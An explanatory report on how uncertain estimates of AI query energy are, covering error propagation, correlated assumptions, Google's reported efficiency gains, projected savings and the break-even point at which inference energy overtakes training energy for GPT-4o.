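The result is uncertain by a factor of about 4 in each direction. Errors of a factor of 2 in all four inputs could combine to a factor of 16, but if each input independently has a 5% chance of being more than twice its estimate, the chance that all four are is about 1 in 160,000.

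The same rule works for unequal factors. Epoch AI's formula multiplies or divides by output length, active parameters, utilisation, the share of maximum power and PUE, which is included in the 1,500 watts. With the ranges in the sensitivity table, these five give a central value of about 0.27 Wh and a combined factor of 4.3, or a range of roughly 0.06 to 1.2 Wh. Multiplying the five factors together would give a factor of 19.

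The largest uncertainties almost completely determine the combined uncertainty, because the formula squares each one. If OpenAI published its exact PUE, the combined uncertainty would stay at a factor of 4.3. If it published its utilisation, the factor would fall to 3.2. Converting electricity to emissions adds the whole range for carbon intensity, but this raises the factor only from 4.3 to 5.7.

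### Errors that are not independent

The rule fails when one mistake affects several inputs, and the true range can then be narrower or wider.

Some errors offset each other because the assumptions behind them are linked. A chip that does less arithmetic also draws less power, so 5% utilisation is unlikely to occur together with 90% of maximum power. When Oviedo and colleagues modelled a server's power as rising linearly with its speed, the median energy estimate rose by only 3% for ordinary queries and 20% for long ones. GPT-4o's total size and the share of its parameters that are active are also linked. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4o was highly capable for mid-2024, which is harder to achieve with few active parameters, so a small model with a very small active share is especially unlikely.

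Batch size and utilisation largely describe the same effect, because companies get more arithmetic out of each chip by using larger batches. Multiplying the two rows of the table together would count that effect twice.

Deliberately cautious assumptions all err in the same direction, so their errors multiply instead of partly cancelling. Epoch AI chose high values for GPT-4o's size and the length of its reply, which together raise the estimate 3.7-fold, from 0.08 to 0.3 Wh. High values are sensible in an argument that 3 Wh is too high, but they make 0.3 Wh a poor central estimate for a short chat.

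The most serious mistake is to treat an error that every query shares as if it were independent for each query. Suppose a simulation picks a new model size at random for each of a billion queries. The overestimates and underestimates would cancel almost perfectly, and the yearly total would look accurate to a tiny fraction of a percent. In reality, the queries all go to one model, so a wrong guess about its size shifts every estimate in the same direction and the errors don't cancel.

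Garland and Heneghan avoid this by drawing the model once per simulated year. They choose with equal probability among four designs, based on the open models Mistral Large 3, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, and use the chosen design for every request the university makes that year. For a university with 20,000 students, they estimate an average of 17.3 MWh a year, with 90% of the simulated results between 3.1 and 47.1 MWh, a 15-fold range. This range is far wider than the 391 to 463 GWh that Jegham and colleagues give for GPT-4o worldwide, and more believable.

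### Why estimates age

Even a correct estimate can be out of date within a year. Google's median Gemini prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than in May 2024. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier, which multiply to about 32. Among the improvements they list are:

- mixture-of-experts designs
- arithmetic with fewer digits
- small models trained on the outputs of larger ones, such as Gemini Flash
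- speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the text and a large one checks it
- larger batches, which the smaller models make possible without slowing replies

Working backwards from the reported fall, the median prompt used about 7.9 Wh in May 2024. That is surprisingly high, at twice what BLOOM used on a research cluster without batching and about 26 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, which was released that month. A very large or little-used model may have served the median prompt. Elsworth and colleagues attribute very high values partly to models with low utilisation. If the median in May 2024 had been 1 Wh, the fall would have been fourfold.

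Google's median is the average energy per prompt of whichever model serves the middle prompt, so a shift in prompts between models can change the median much more than the mean. Suppose a heavy model uses 2 Wh per prompt and a light one 0.2 Wh, and neither becomes more efficient. If the light model's share of prompts grows from 45% to 55%, the reported median falls from 2 to 0.2 Wh, while the mean falls only 15%, from 1.19 to 1.01 Wh. Vahdat and Dean acknowledge in a footnote that the median can vary as Google adds models and user behavior changes.

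Elsworth and colleagues do not separate improvements within a model from a switch to a smaller one, so the switch could account for up to the full factor of 23. Switching does save electricity when the smaller model answers a question equally well, but it is no reason to think that Gemini's total electricity use per prompt fell 33-fold.

Oviedo and colleagues expect further savings of 8 to 20 times from methods that companies already use in places or will probably adopt with the next generation of models or chips. They estimated three groups separately, each starting from a median of 0.31 Wh:

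| Source of savings | Range of gains | Median after this change alone |
|---|---|---|
| Models (distillation, fewer digits, better designs) | 1.5–10 times | 0.08 Wh |
| Serving software and routing easy queries to small models | 1.5–5 times | 0.11 Wh |
| Chips and data centres | 1.5–2.5 times | 0.16 Wh |

Multiplying the top of each range would give a 125-fold saving, but they combine moderate gains instead because the methods overlap. Their cautious case is 1.5 × 2 × 2.5, or about 8, and their optimistic case is 2 × 2.5 × 4, or 20. An ordinary query would then use between 0.016 and 0.04 Wh. The services that OpenAI and Google measured may already use some of these methods, so dividing a company's current figure by 20 would probably overstate the remaining savings.

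Hardware assumptions also go out of date. Most outside estimates for GPT-4o use the speed and power of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* introduced an inference chip that the company designed itself, with higher throughput per kilowatt. As OpenAI moves queries to this chip, H100-based estimates will apply to fewer of them.

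Forecasts that ignore efficiency gains have been far too high before. Oviedo and colleagues cite a 1999 warning that the internet could use half of the US electricity supply by 2010, but data centres' share peaked at about 2%. Greater efficiency could still increase use enough to cancel the savings.

### Which inputs decide the break-even time

Several of the inputs that affect a yearly total have no effect on the break-even time. If a company trains and serves a model on the same kind of chip in the same kind of data centre, then the chip's speed, its maximum power and the PUE all cancel. What remains is

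$$N^* = \frac{C_{\text{train}}}{C_{\text{query}}} \times \frac{u_{\text{query}}}{u_{\text{train}}} \times \frac{p_{\text{train}}}{p_{\text{query}}}$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $u$ the utilisation and $p$ the share of maximum power. For GPT-4o, Epoch AI's figures give $10^{25}$ to $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations for the final training run and $10^{14}$ for a query. With utilisation of 40% in training and 10% in inference, and full power in training against 70%, the break-even number is 36 to 179 billion queries. Carbon intensity and water rates do not appear at all. They matter only to someone comparing the emissions or water of training and inference, and they cancel there too if both happen on the same grid.

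The next table again changes one input at a time, starting from 50 GWh of training energy, 0.3 Wh per query and a billion queries a day, which together give a break-even time of 167 days.

| Input | Range | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|
| Queries a day | 6 billion to 10 million | 28 days to 46 years |
| What counts as training | 10 GWh (lowest final run) to 216 GWh (all development) | 33 to 720 days |
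| Energy per query | 1.2 to 0.06 Wh | 42 to 833 days |
| Share of long queries | 10% to none | 72 to 167 days |

For most models, traffic determines whether inference uses more energy than training. At 10 million queries a day, inference does not come close to overtaking training, whatever the other inputs are. For a product as popular as ChatGPT, the result depends on what counts as training and on the energy per query. GPT-4o was OpenAI's main model for about 450 days, so at a billion queries a day it would have answered 450 billion queries. Inference would have overtaken a 50 GWh training run if the average query used more than 0.11 Wh, and 200 GWh of development if it used more than 0.44 Wh.

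The baseline of 0.3 Wh lies between the two break-even values. The conclusion that inference uses more energy than training is fairly safe, because the average would have to fall by almost a factor of three to reverse it, and long queries push the average up. The comparison between inference and development could go either way. If a tenth of queries were long, the average would be about 0.7 Wh and inference would use more energy than development as well. If nearly all of them were short chats, development would still use more.

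Future efficiency gains would lengthen the time inference takes to overtake training in energy use. Better chips reduce the energy used by both, so only savings from models and serving software affect the break-even time. Oviedo and colleagues put these savings at 5-fold in their cautious case and 10-fold in their optimistic one. With the same training energy and a billion queries a day, the break-even time would rise from 167 days to between 830 and 1,670, longer than GPT-4o was OpenAI's main model. At 6 billion queries a day, it would be 140 to 280 days.
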